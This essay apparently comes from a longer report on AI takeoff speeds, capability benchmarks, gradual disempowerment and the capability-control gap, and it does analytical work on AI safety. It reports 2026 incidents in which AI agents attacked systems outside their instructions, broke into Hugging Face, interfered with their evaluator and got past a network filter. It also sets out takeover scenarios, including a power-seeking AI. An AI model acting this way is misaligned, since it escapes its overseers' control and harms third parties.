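The same lead in months can equal very different leads in index points. On an index that rises 15 points a year, a six-month lead equals 7.5 points. If AI speeds up research tenfold, it equals 75 points. Neither figure measures what the leader could do with its advantage. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, says that if a six-month lead in AI meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology, it would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else. Outsiders also see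 mainly the models that companies release, so they may misjudge the size of a lead inside a laboratory.

### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Davidson distinguishes between *capability takeoff*, which is how fast AI systems improve, and *impact takeoff*, which is how fast their effects grow in a given part of the world. Bostrom's and Davidson's timescales measure capability takeoff, while Christiano's test measures impact takeoff.

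If people succeed in aligning AI, Davidson weakly expects its impact to grow more slowly than its capabilities. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from being used in 20 per cent of economic tasks to being used in more than 95 per cent. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations that stand to lose will try to block the change, and people will hesitate to let machines make important decisions.

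Few of these obstacles exist inside an AI company, which can use a new system for its own research at once. A company's AI might do a tenth of the company's research in January and all of it by September. The managers might keep the newest systems for research, expecting this to extend their lead more than selling access would. Customers would still use the January model, hospitals and courts would work as before, and national output would grow by 2 per cent. A takeoff would have occurred inside the company with little effect outside it. Davidson estimated a probability of about 15 per cent that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when systems capable of disempowering humanity arrived, though he called this estimate especially shaky.

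The effects could then come all at once. A company that had finished improving its systems would have a strong incentive to sell them, and highly capable AI might get through regulatory barriers quickly, for example by honestly persuading officials to allow its use. Davidson expects impact to grow faster than capability if AI is misaligned, because its effects could jump when the systems realise that together they can take control, even if their capabilities had risen smoothly until then.

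Cotra's proposed measure is closer to what outsiders would experience. She imagines that AI automates all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, then counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, the count stays low for months while AI improves its own software, then rises to centuries of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the count rises over years, because the feedback becomes strong only after machines also take over the physical work of making chips and other hardware. She suspects most people who doubt the risks expect the count to barely rise. Cotra notes that the AI systems' own cognitive abilities would improve rapidly but smoothly even if physical technology leapt suddenly.

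The effect on institutions needs a separate measure. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes an absorption test, which treats AI as continuous with the past if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, and as a break if it overwhelms them within months. The test is rough, since labour markets may adapt while schools do not. But it covers the organisations whose survival people care about, which an index of model ability leaves out.

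### What the data show

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that since the first ones were released in September 2024, the best score has risen linearly at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

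The trend therefore steepened without an obvious jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the older rate of 8 points a year, that gain of 6 points would have taken nine months. It took about three, so the discontinuity was six months. At 14 points a year, the discontinuity was only two months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the true gain could have been several points larger or smaller.

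Scores on the index have grown at a similar rate in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 16 points a year between the two.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration in this measure to October 2024, a few months after the bend in its own index.

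Whether the horizon appears to rise steadily or explosively depends on the scale. If it doubles every four months, a horizon of one hour becomes eight hours after a year and 64 after two. The second year adds eight times as many hours as the first, though both years contain three doublings. Epoch AI analyses the logarithm of the horizon, which is a sensible way to look for changes in pace because steady doubling appears as a straight line. But an employer who wants to know when AI can do a week's work unsupervised will care about the number of hours.

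METR's current tasks also cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026), which gives the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". If the next two models had true horizons of 30 and 300 hours, METR could report only that both were above 16 hours and would miss the tenfold jump.

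A horizon is also specific to one kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks whose results are easy to check. If that is right, someone who tests only such tasks will report much faster progress that year than someone who tests a mixture.

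Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve, have risen in large jumps rather than steadily. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's release. The foundation recorded 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with context-management software that OpenAI had designed. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes from that software and does not measure progress over time.

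The AI Impacts measure gives very different results for this leap. There is too little earlier data for the July score to count. Assuming the best systems had been gaining half a point a year, July's gain of nearly 30 points would equal 59 years of progress at that rate. September's score has two earlier readings, from March and July. A straight line through them rises by about 7.4 points a month and predicts roughly 40 per cent for early September, so Astra was about three months ahead of the trend. An exponential curve through the same readings predicts about 120 per cent, which is impossible, and Astra's score counts as a slowdown relative to that curve.

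An analyst could therefore call 2026 smooth on Epoch's index, abrupt on ARC-AGI-3 and impossible to judge on METR's horizon. These measures differ partly because of how people choose tests. A new benchmark is useful only if current systems fail it, so its designers look for tasks on which scores start near zero, and later success tends to look like a leap. Once scores approach 100 per cent, the benchmark no longer shows further improvement. A composite index hides much of both effects because it combines tests with scores near the bottom and tests with scores near the top. It also hides a real leap in one ability if the others advance as usual.

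### The dispute over "emergent" jumps

Researchers had argued about a similar problem in language models several years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these "emergent" abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they were right, steady growth in computing power could produce sudden new abilities.

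Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. In arithmetic tests, for instance, the usual method counts an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. When they gave partial credit for close answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

Suppose, for example, that a task has fifty steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent.

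| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step of a long task from 90 to 99 per cent looks like ordinary engineering progress, but it can take the model from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way, but the jump in its scores in 2026 could reflect a smaller improvement in the underlying ability.

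Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have the better explanation of many such curves, but the thresholds are still important. A hacker who completes 45 of the 50 steps in an attack may achieve nothing, so defenders need to know when a model can complete all 50. Scores for partial success can give defenders early warning if somebody records them and knows which steps matter.

### The five cases

These measures can replace some of the looser descriptions of the five running cases. Several entries are inferences, because not all the writers described their scenarios in these terms.

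| Case | Human level to superintelligence | Christiano's test | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Leader's distance from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated within months | Under a year | Probably fast | Perhaps a year or two | Grows large as research speeds up |
| Continuous but fast growth | Under a year, on Davidson's guess | Slow | About three years | Small |
| Slow diffusion | Does not apply | No takeoff, if output never doubles in a year | Not stated | Small |
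| Brain emulation first | Not stated | Depends on growth beforehand | Possibly very short | Small |
| Deliberately slowed transition | About five years, mostly a pause | Depends on growth beforehand | Several years, by agreement | Almost none between the two powers |

None of the five cases requires a jump equal to ten years of progress. The case in which AI automates research within months and the case of continuous growth may even follow the same course in the laboratory during the final year. An observer who had only a smooth capability index could not tell them apart.

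Brain emulation is gradual by one measure but may be sudden by others. Hanson expects no single project to get far ahead of the rest, so his scenario is gradual in the sense he and Yudkowsky debated. But a working emulation of a whole brain could do nearly everything its original could. If other AI had not already taken over a fifth of cognitive tasks, the period Davidson measures might be very short once emulations became cheap enough to use. Hanson also expects the world economy to double in months after that. Whether this counts as fast on Christiano's test depends on growth in the preceding years.

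Even Plan A, the deliberately slowed scenario, may be a fast takeoff. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the AI Futures Project's advice as "slow everything down", but Plan A's triple-digit growth in the 2030s means that output at least doubles within a year. By Christiano's definition, that is a fast takeoff unless output also doubles over an earlier four-year interval.

Evidence against slow diffusion would have to come from outside the laboratory. If firms, schools and public services changed how they work within months, that would be strong evidence, much stronger than another large gain on a benchmark.

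## Judging whether human values and institutions survive

Measures of speed and continuity leave out what people still have after the transition. A takeoff can pass Christiano's test for slowness whether it ends with voters still choosing their governments or with everyone dead. Asking whether "human values survive" is also too coarse, because a transition could leave everyone alive and well fed but without a say in anything important, or kill millions of people but leave the survivors with working courts and parliaments.

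### Six parts of preservation

It helps to judge six things separately and to look for a sign of each that outsiders could observe.

| Part | What to ask | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and physical safety | Do people stay alive and secure? | Deaths from AI-related attacks, accidents and shortages |
| Human control over AI | Can people stop or redirect the systems that matter? | How often orders to stop take effect; how much money AI systems spend unsupervised |
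| Spread of power | Could one company, state or AI override all the others? | The largest holder's share of AI computing power; how many people a government needs in order to use force |
| Working political and economic institutions | Do elections, courts and markets still respond to people? | Whether a change of government changes policy; labour's share of national income |
| Continuity of culture and values | Do people still make culture, pass it on and change it for reasons they accept? | The share of widely consumed content that people make |
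| Ability to correct mistakes | Can people later undo a decision? | Whether anyone has reversed a major decision about AI, and how long it took |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes three of these signs: unsupervised spending by AI systems, labour's share of income, and the share of popular content that people make. It also suggests measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them.

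Each sign can mislead. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a steep fall would be striking, but people who lost their wages might keep their influence if they owned the machines. Until somebody orders a system to stop, one that would refuse looks just as controllable as one that would obey.

The parts also depend on one another. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough stability among rival powers for anyone to develop such an arrangement. If they are right, a scenario in which the great powers are close to war should rarely score high on human control.

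### How a sudden transition could destroy them

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the familiar sudden catastrophe "decisive". Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is making paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach once someone switches the system off. The AI therefore acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring everything else. Finance, industry and energy networks are closely connected, so control of one gives it a way into the next. Nothing limits this AI in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number of predators, and each round of acquisition leaves people less able to intervene.

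In this sequence, people first lose control over AI and the ability to correct the mistake, and then they lose their lives. Their institutions need not decay beforehand, and a parliament could work well right up until it lost its power.

Hanson thinks such a takeover is unlikely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that biological humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. He argues that to overpower the rest, one venture would have to keep its key innovation from its rivals while it grew and manage enormous internal coordination problems. The essay replies that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy of its own.

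One reader pointed out that this reply can't explain why the AI's owners failed to notice the early stages of its explosive growth, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after that growth. Another reader answered that the owners might miss the early stages anyway, because developers had no good measure of dangerous capabilities and no automatic way to halt a training run that showed them. The dispute therefore depends partly on how well companies monitor their own systems, which outsiders can check.

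A company or state with a decisive lead could concentrate power in a few hands even if its AI obeyed every order. Rulers have always needed people to enforce their will. As Kulveit and colleagues explain, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both checks, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. A president who wants to close parliament today needs thousands of people to cooperate, but with automated forces, a few people with the right access codes might be enough.

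### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without a coup, a rogue AI or any jump in capability. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. People easily overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has seen a state or an economy that could do without them.

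People can buy things mainly because they can earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, so production largely follows what people want. A firm that insists on human decisions where AI decides faster and better will lose business to firms that let AI decide. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

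*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar path as a flowchart, from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic necessities. Because no single AI causes the harm, much of the protection has to come later, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Culture has been protected differently, because harmful ideas need people to spread them and communities that adopt very destructive ones tend to lose out to others. If AI systems create, select and pass on most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely even while harming the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text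 entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments reasons to educate them and share power with them. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might still hold elections, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise the politicians and run the services, and votes would have less and less effect.

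One objection is that these systems can restrain each other. For example, a state could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the burden from one system to another. The payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of wealth and decisions. If people's income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of total income would fall from 100 to 3 per cent. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

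The step from relative to absolute disempowerment needs more support than the rest of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The example shows that owning capital doesn't guarantee keeping power. But most aristocrats kept their lives and much of their property, so it is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. The aristocrats also lived under laws that other humans made and enforced, which people in an economy run by AI might not.

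### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe with *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust any source of information,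 so they can't organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The causes build up over more than a decade but the collapse is abrupt, so calling this scenario "gradual" describes only the buildup. The scenario also damages the six parts in a different order from the paperclip story. Trust and institutions weaken first, and large numbers of people are in physical danger only near the end.

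Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world. But most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent.

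### Resistance and reform

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which one loss leads to the next, and that the people in them are almost onlookers. Jedlička thinks the accounts give technology too much power over events and that such a smooth decline is unlikely.

The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of a similar response to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and striking writers' demands for rules on how AI is used. He can imagine societies splitting between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced. Countries would also diverge. The European Union's labour and welfare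 protections might cushion job losses, for instance, while China's Communist Party could control how fast the country adopts AI.

He adds that people may respond before advanced AI exists. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, expecting a technological singularity could lead governments and movements to redirect AI development. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could even prevent the technological singularity.

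Both accounts consider resistance, so the charge that they leave it out is partly overstated. The disagreement is mostly about whether resistance would work. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and she allows for local recoveries and discusses stabilising feedback that can contain a disruption up to some threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to strengthen human influence. They also discuss protest and revolution, which they expect to become much less effective against automated security forces.

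Jedlička's own examples suggest that resistance has its best chance while the economy still depends on human work. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Workers who later won concessions by striking could do so because employers needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that leverage.

Successful resistance can also do damage. Jedlička says the printing press contributed to the Reformation and, more tentatively, to conflicts such as the Thirty Years' War. A revolt against AI might restore human control but ruin a country's courts and markets, and he notes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that have often corrected their course might not be able to do so with an AI more capable than themselves. His objection is a good reason to expect a wider range of outcomes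 from a gradual transition, some better than Kulveit and colleagues describe and some more violent.

### Copying brains to preserve values

Brain emulation would avoid the problem of teaching human values to a machine, because an accurate software copy of a person's brain should already have that person's values. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes the most direct version, in which researchers emulate unusually decent people, then speed up the copies and add to their brains. It argues that faithful copies can make good decisions, directly or indirectly, if humans can, and that no plan has any hope of success if humans can't.

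Bostrom was less confident. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of his book, he thought an emulation might need to be more accurate to keep the original person's values than to do useful work. An employer could therefore be satisfied with an emulation that had lost some of that person's conscience. People are often not very nice in the first place, and nobody knows how emulations would behave after engineers modified them.

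He also worried that engineers studying the brain in order to copy it might learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods but isn't a copy of anyone. Such an AI could arrive before emulation does, without the values that made emulation attractive.

Even if emulations came first, someone might later build other kinds of advanced AI, causing a second transition. Bostrom thought the second transition should be less explosive because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and that they might be better able than ordinary humans to control the new AI. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is included.

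Competition could change the values of a population of emulations even if every copy were perfect. Kulveit and colleagues summarise Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which competition fills the economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Suppose one emulation in a hundred is willing to work without rest, and employers copy these so often that their number doubles every month, while the others double every two months. After fourteen months the tireless ones are in the majority, so the population's values have shifted even though no individual emulation's values have changed.

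Emulating a human brain is also far beyond present technology. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as essential to it. By late 2024 researchers had mapped an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. A working emulation would also need to reproduce how the cells and their connections behave, which a wiring map does not fully show.

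### Which values count

Hanson questions whether AI should have to preserve our values. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he observed that human values changed faster whenever human capacities grew faster. Lifespans have not shortened to match, so older people increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* argues that, even without AI, our descendants would by default stop sharing our values. Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that AI descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly conquered the world would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

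In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributed some of the alarm about AI to prejudice and fear of change. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he called for people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. He returned to the theme in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

People disagree about how much human values can change. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker named Katja suggests that core values such as happiness have changed little, and that biology may keep humans from abandoning them but wouldn't do the same for an AI. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

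The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs for human jobs to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws against violence will still protect people if AIs have most of the hard power. He finds the argument about drift more interesting, and grants for the sake of argument that even without AI, future humans would create a world that we would find worthless after full reflection. In that case, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more influence over its values, and the worry about AI would remain.

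Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't made them more like us. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have shown him why it was wrong, he would have seen that preventing its abolition would be a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

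In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes parts of Hanson's critique as implausible but still feels real discomfort about controlling the values of future people.

Carlsmith is right that we shouldn't be indifferent to what AIs value, because expecting some loss from ordinary human change doesn't make a much larger loss acceptable. But Hanson is right that a standard that allowed no change would condemn the children of every generation. In practice, the dispute mainly affects one of the six parts, culture and values, since Hanson presumably also objects to AIs that kill people or overthrow governments. An analyst can give that part two marks, one for how far culture and values have moved and one for whether people would accept the change on reflection, so that readers can see how much the assessment depends on the choice of standard.

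### Preservation and lock-in

If a transition had preserved all the institutions of Aristotle's Athens, it would have preserved slavery. Present institutions have faults too, and Kulveit and colleagues say they are not arguing that these systems are just. A high mark for institutions means that they still work and respond to people, not that they treat everyone fairly.

Lock-in goes further by making the faults practically impossible to remove. Jedlička explains that technologies often become locked in, even when better ones exist, because people have coordinated around them, spent money on them or built routines on them. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard distance between the rails. The same standard spread in the United States after the Union won the Civil War, replacing more than twenty others. Changing the rails now would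 be enormously expensive, but a determined government could do it. If an AI enforced a constitution and could prevent anyone from amending it, no later government could change it at any expense.

Preserving a court means keeping its power to overturn its own earlier decisions. Keeping the decisions but abolishing that power is lock-in. A world that permanently enforced today's most popular values might therefore score high on continuity and as low as possible on the ability to correct mistakes. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction when he says that steering the future away from worthless values is compatible with leaving room for moral progress.

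The distinction is harder to apply to rules that protect people's ability to correct mistakes. A constitution that forbids abolishing elections is deliberately hard to change, but it helps later generations change almost everything else. The analyst has to consider which decisions a rule prevents or allows.

### The five cases

The marks below describe each of the five running cases as if it had happened. They don't account for how likely each case is or how much weight each part should get.

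| Case | Safety | Control over AI | Spread of power | Institutions | Culture and values | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated within months | Lost in one ending | Lost, or held by a few | Very poor | Very poor | Poor | Very poor |
| Continuous but fast growth | Uncertain | Declining | Fair | Strained | Uncertain | Fair at first |
| Slow diffusion | Good | Good | Mixed | Good, faults included | Good, with some drift | Good |
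| Brain emulation first | Uncertain | Mixed | Fair | Poor | Good at first | Uncertain |
| Deliberately slowed transition | Good | Good until about 2040 | Mixed | Good, if leaders act wisely | Fairly good | Good until about 2040 |

*AI 2027*, in which research is automated within months, scores lowest because it ends in either extinction or oligarchy. Some human values survive under the oligarchy, but most people have little say in which ones.

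With continuous but fast growth, no project gets far enough ahead to rule the others, and society sees weaker systems fail before it has to rely on stronger ones. The danger comes from competition. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* points out that people who let AI make quick decisions for reasons they can't follow will gain resources at the expense of people who don't, so human supervision might quickly disappear. One of Carlsmith's readers argues that AIs might not unite against humans, since clever people have never united against everyone else. Another replies that if the AIs aren't aligned, the result for humans could be much the same anyway.

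Slow diffusion gets the best marks overall. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, but under slow diffusion people keep many of their roles for decades. Existing inequalities would probably survive too, so the spread of power gets only a mixed mark. Dependence on AI could also grow without any event alarming enough to make people resist it. Whether the extra time would help them respond is a separate question.

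Brain emulation would preserve human culture well at first but institutions poorly, because courts and elections that run at human speed would have to govern a population that thinks much faster and can copy itself. If Hanson is right that no venture would dominate, biological humans might live comfortably off their property, but they would have little influence over what happened next.

Plan A, the deliberately slowed transition, keeps AI under human control through the 2030s and gives people time to correct errors. Its mark for institutions depends on the assumption that American leaders choose well. Power stays divided between two governments, which is safer than having one in charge but leaves everyone else with limited influence. The large yearly payments to citizens would also create the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. If the AIs that receive the ultimate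 powers around 2040 turn out to be misaligned, people may be unable to take those powers back.

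## Testing the claim that slower is safer

Of the five running cases, slow diffusion scored best on preservation, and the case in which AI automates research within months scored worst. Pace alone may not explain the difference, because *AI 2027* also contains misaligned AI and a race between great powers. To test whether slowness itself preserves anything, an analyst has to imagine the same technology controlled by the same actors and change only how long the transition takes.

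"Slower" can mean that takeoff starts later, that it lasts longer, or that people halt it partway. The reason for the slowness matters too, because good government could both slow the transition and preserve society well, even if the slowness itself didn't help.

### What people could do with more time

The usual argument for a gradual takeoff is that it lets safeguards keep up with capabilities. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets it out in detail. Two people outside OpenAI wrote it to reconstruct the company's reasoning, which they did not fully accept. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can experiment on powerful systems before the most dangerous ones exist. Lawmakers usually respond to problems after they appear, so it helps them to have time between the first very capable systems and later ones. Companies and governments can coordinate once the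 danger is plain, and the public can learn to use AI and guard against its bad effects.

Even in a fairly fast takeoff, continuity also lets developers use each generation of AI to help make the next, only slightly more capable one safe. This *bootstrapping* assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that a harmless assistant can help build a slightly better one that is also harmless. A large jump in capability could prevent this. One reader of the essay also doubted that people could keep checking, because once an AI is smarter than they are, they can test it only with questions whose answers they don't know.

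Events in the summer of 2026 support part of the argument, the prediction that a failure society can survive will make developers act. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems outside their instructions and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

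But a few weeks were not enough. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

### Smooth progress can outrun control

Safeguards may improve even more slowly than AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the difference as the *capability-control gap*:

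G = C(AI) − C(control)

C(AI) is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C(control) is the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever C(AI) rises faster than C(control), even if neither changes suddenly.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability and control could be scored in the same units. Capability starts at 50 and control at 45, and we want to know the gap when capability reaches 100.

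| | Capability gained per year | Control gained per year | Years to reach 100 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 10 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Only capability slows | 5 | 6 | 10 | −5 |
| Both slow equally | 5 | 3 | 10 | 25 |

If capability rises by *a* per year and control by *b*, the final gap is the initial gap plus (1 − *b*/*a*) times the total rise in capability. The length of the transition does not appear in this formula, so slowing capability reduces the final gap only if control slows by a smaller proportion. If safety researchers need new models to study, or if funders lose interest when progress slows, the third row of the table could be closer to the truth than the second.

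Sienicki and Sienicki warn that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the equation helps organise questions but doesn't give a probability of disaster. Knowing whether the gap is widening or narrowing isn't enough to tell whether the margin of safety is adequate. A single score could also hide a broken safeguard if the others improved.

They add a measure that is easier to observe, *control lag*, which occurs when important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Epoch AI's capability index rose at roughly its usual rate this year, so the failure did not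 require a leap in general ability.

Unlike that attack, gradual disempowerment might have no specific date or victim. If laws and safety rules mostly follow alarming events, a slow loss of influence could continue for decades without prompting new laws or rules.

A longer takeoff also gives more developers time to catch up. Suppose each developer has a 3 per cent chance of a disastrous failure in a given year, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance of at least one such failure that year is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Having more developers also makes it harder for one to dominate, so a longer takeoff could spread power more widely while worsening physical safety.

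### Why a gradual takeoff may come sooner

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* argues that, for any fixed amount of research that advanced AI requires, a gradual takeoff gives people less time overall, because useful early systems speed up research and attract money and talent. People often picture a gradual takeoff as giving them more time.

Suppose advanced AI needs twenty years of research at today's pace. If AI leaves researchers' speed unchanged for eight years, doubles it for four and quadruples it for one more, they do 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 years' worth of research in thirteen years.

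The result depends on what the comparison holds fixed. One reader suggested fixing the date at which AI is half as advanced as AGI, instead of the total research required. In that reader's example, scaled to the same twenty years, AGI still arrives after twenty years in a sudden takeoff but takes twenty-five in a gradual one. Another reader pointed out that a gradual takeoff won't come sooner if investors are already funding all the research that could usefully be done. A gradual takeoff could also be far off if every improvement is hard, and a sudden one could come soon if explosive growth needs only modest abilities.

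Still, the argument is right that a gradual takeoff may give people more time with powerful AI but less time to prepare before it arrives.

### OpenAI's argument for starting early

In 2023, Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected an early start to produce a slower takeoff because it seemed more amenable to coordination and there would be less of a *compute overhang*.

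A compute overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but have not yet used. Suppose the available computing power doubles every year and governments ban larger training runs for four years. When the ban ends, developers can use sixteen times as much as before in a single step, instead of doubling four times and checking the result each time. A pause meant to make progress safer could make it more abrupt. Better chips, a sudden inflow of money or a more efficient algorithm could have a similar effect.

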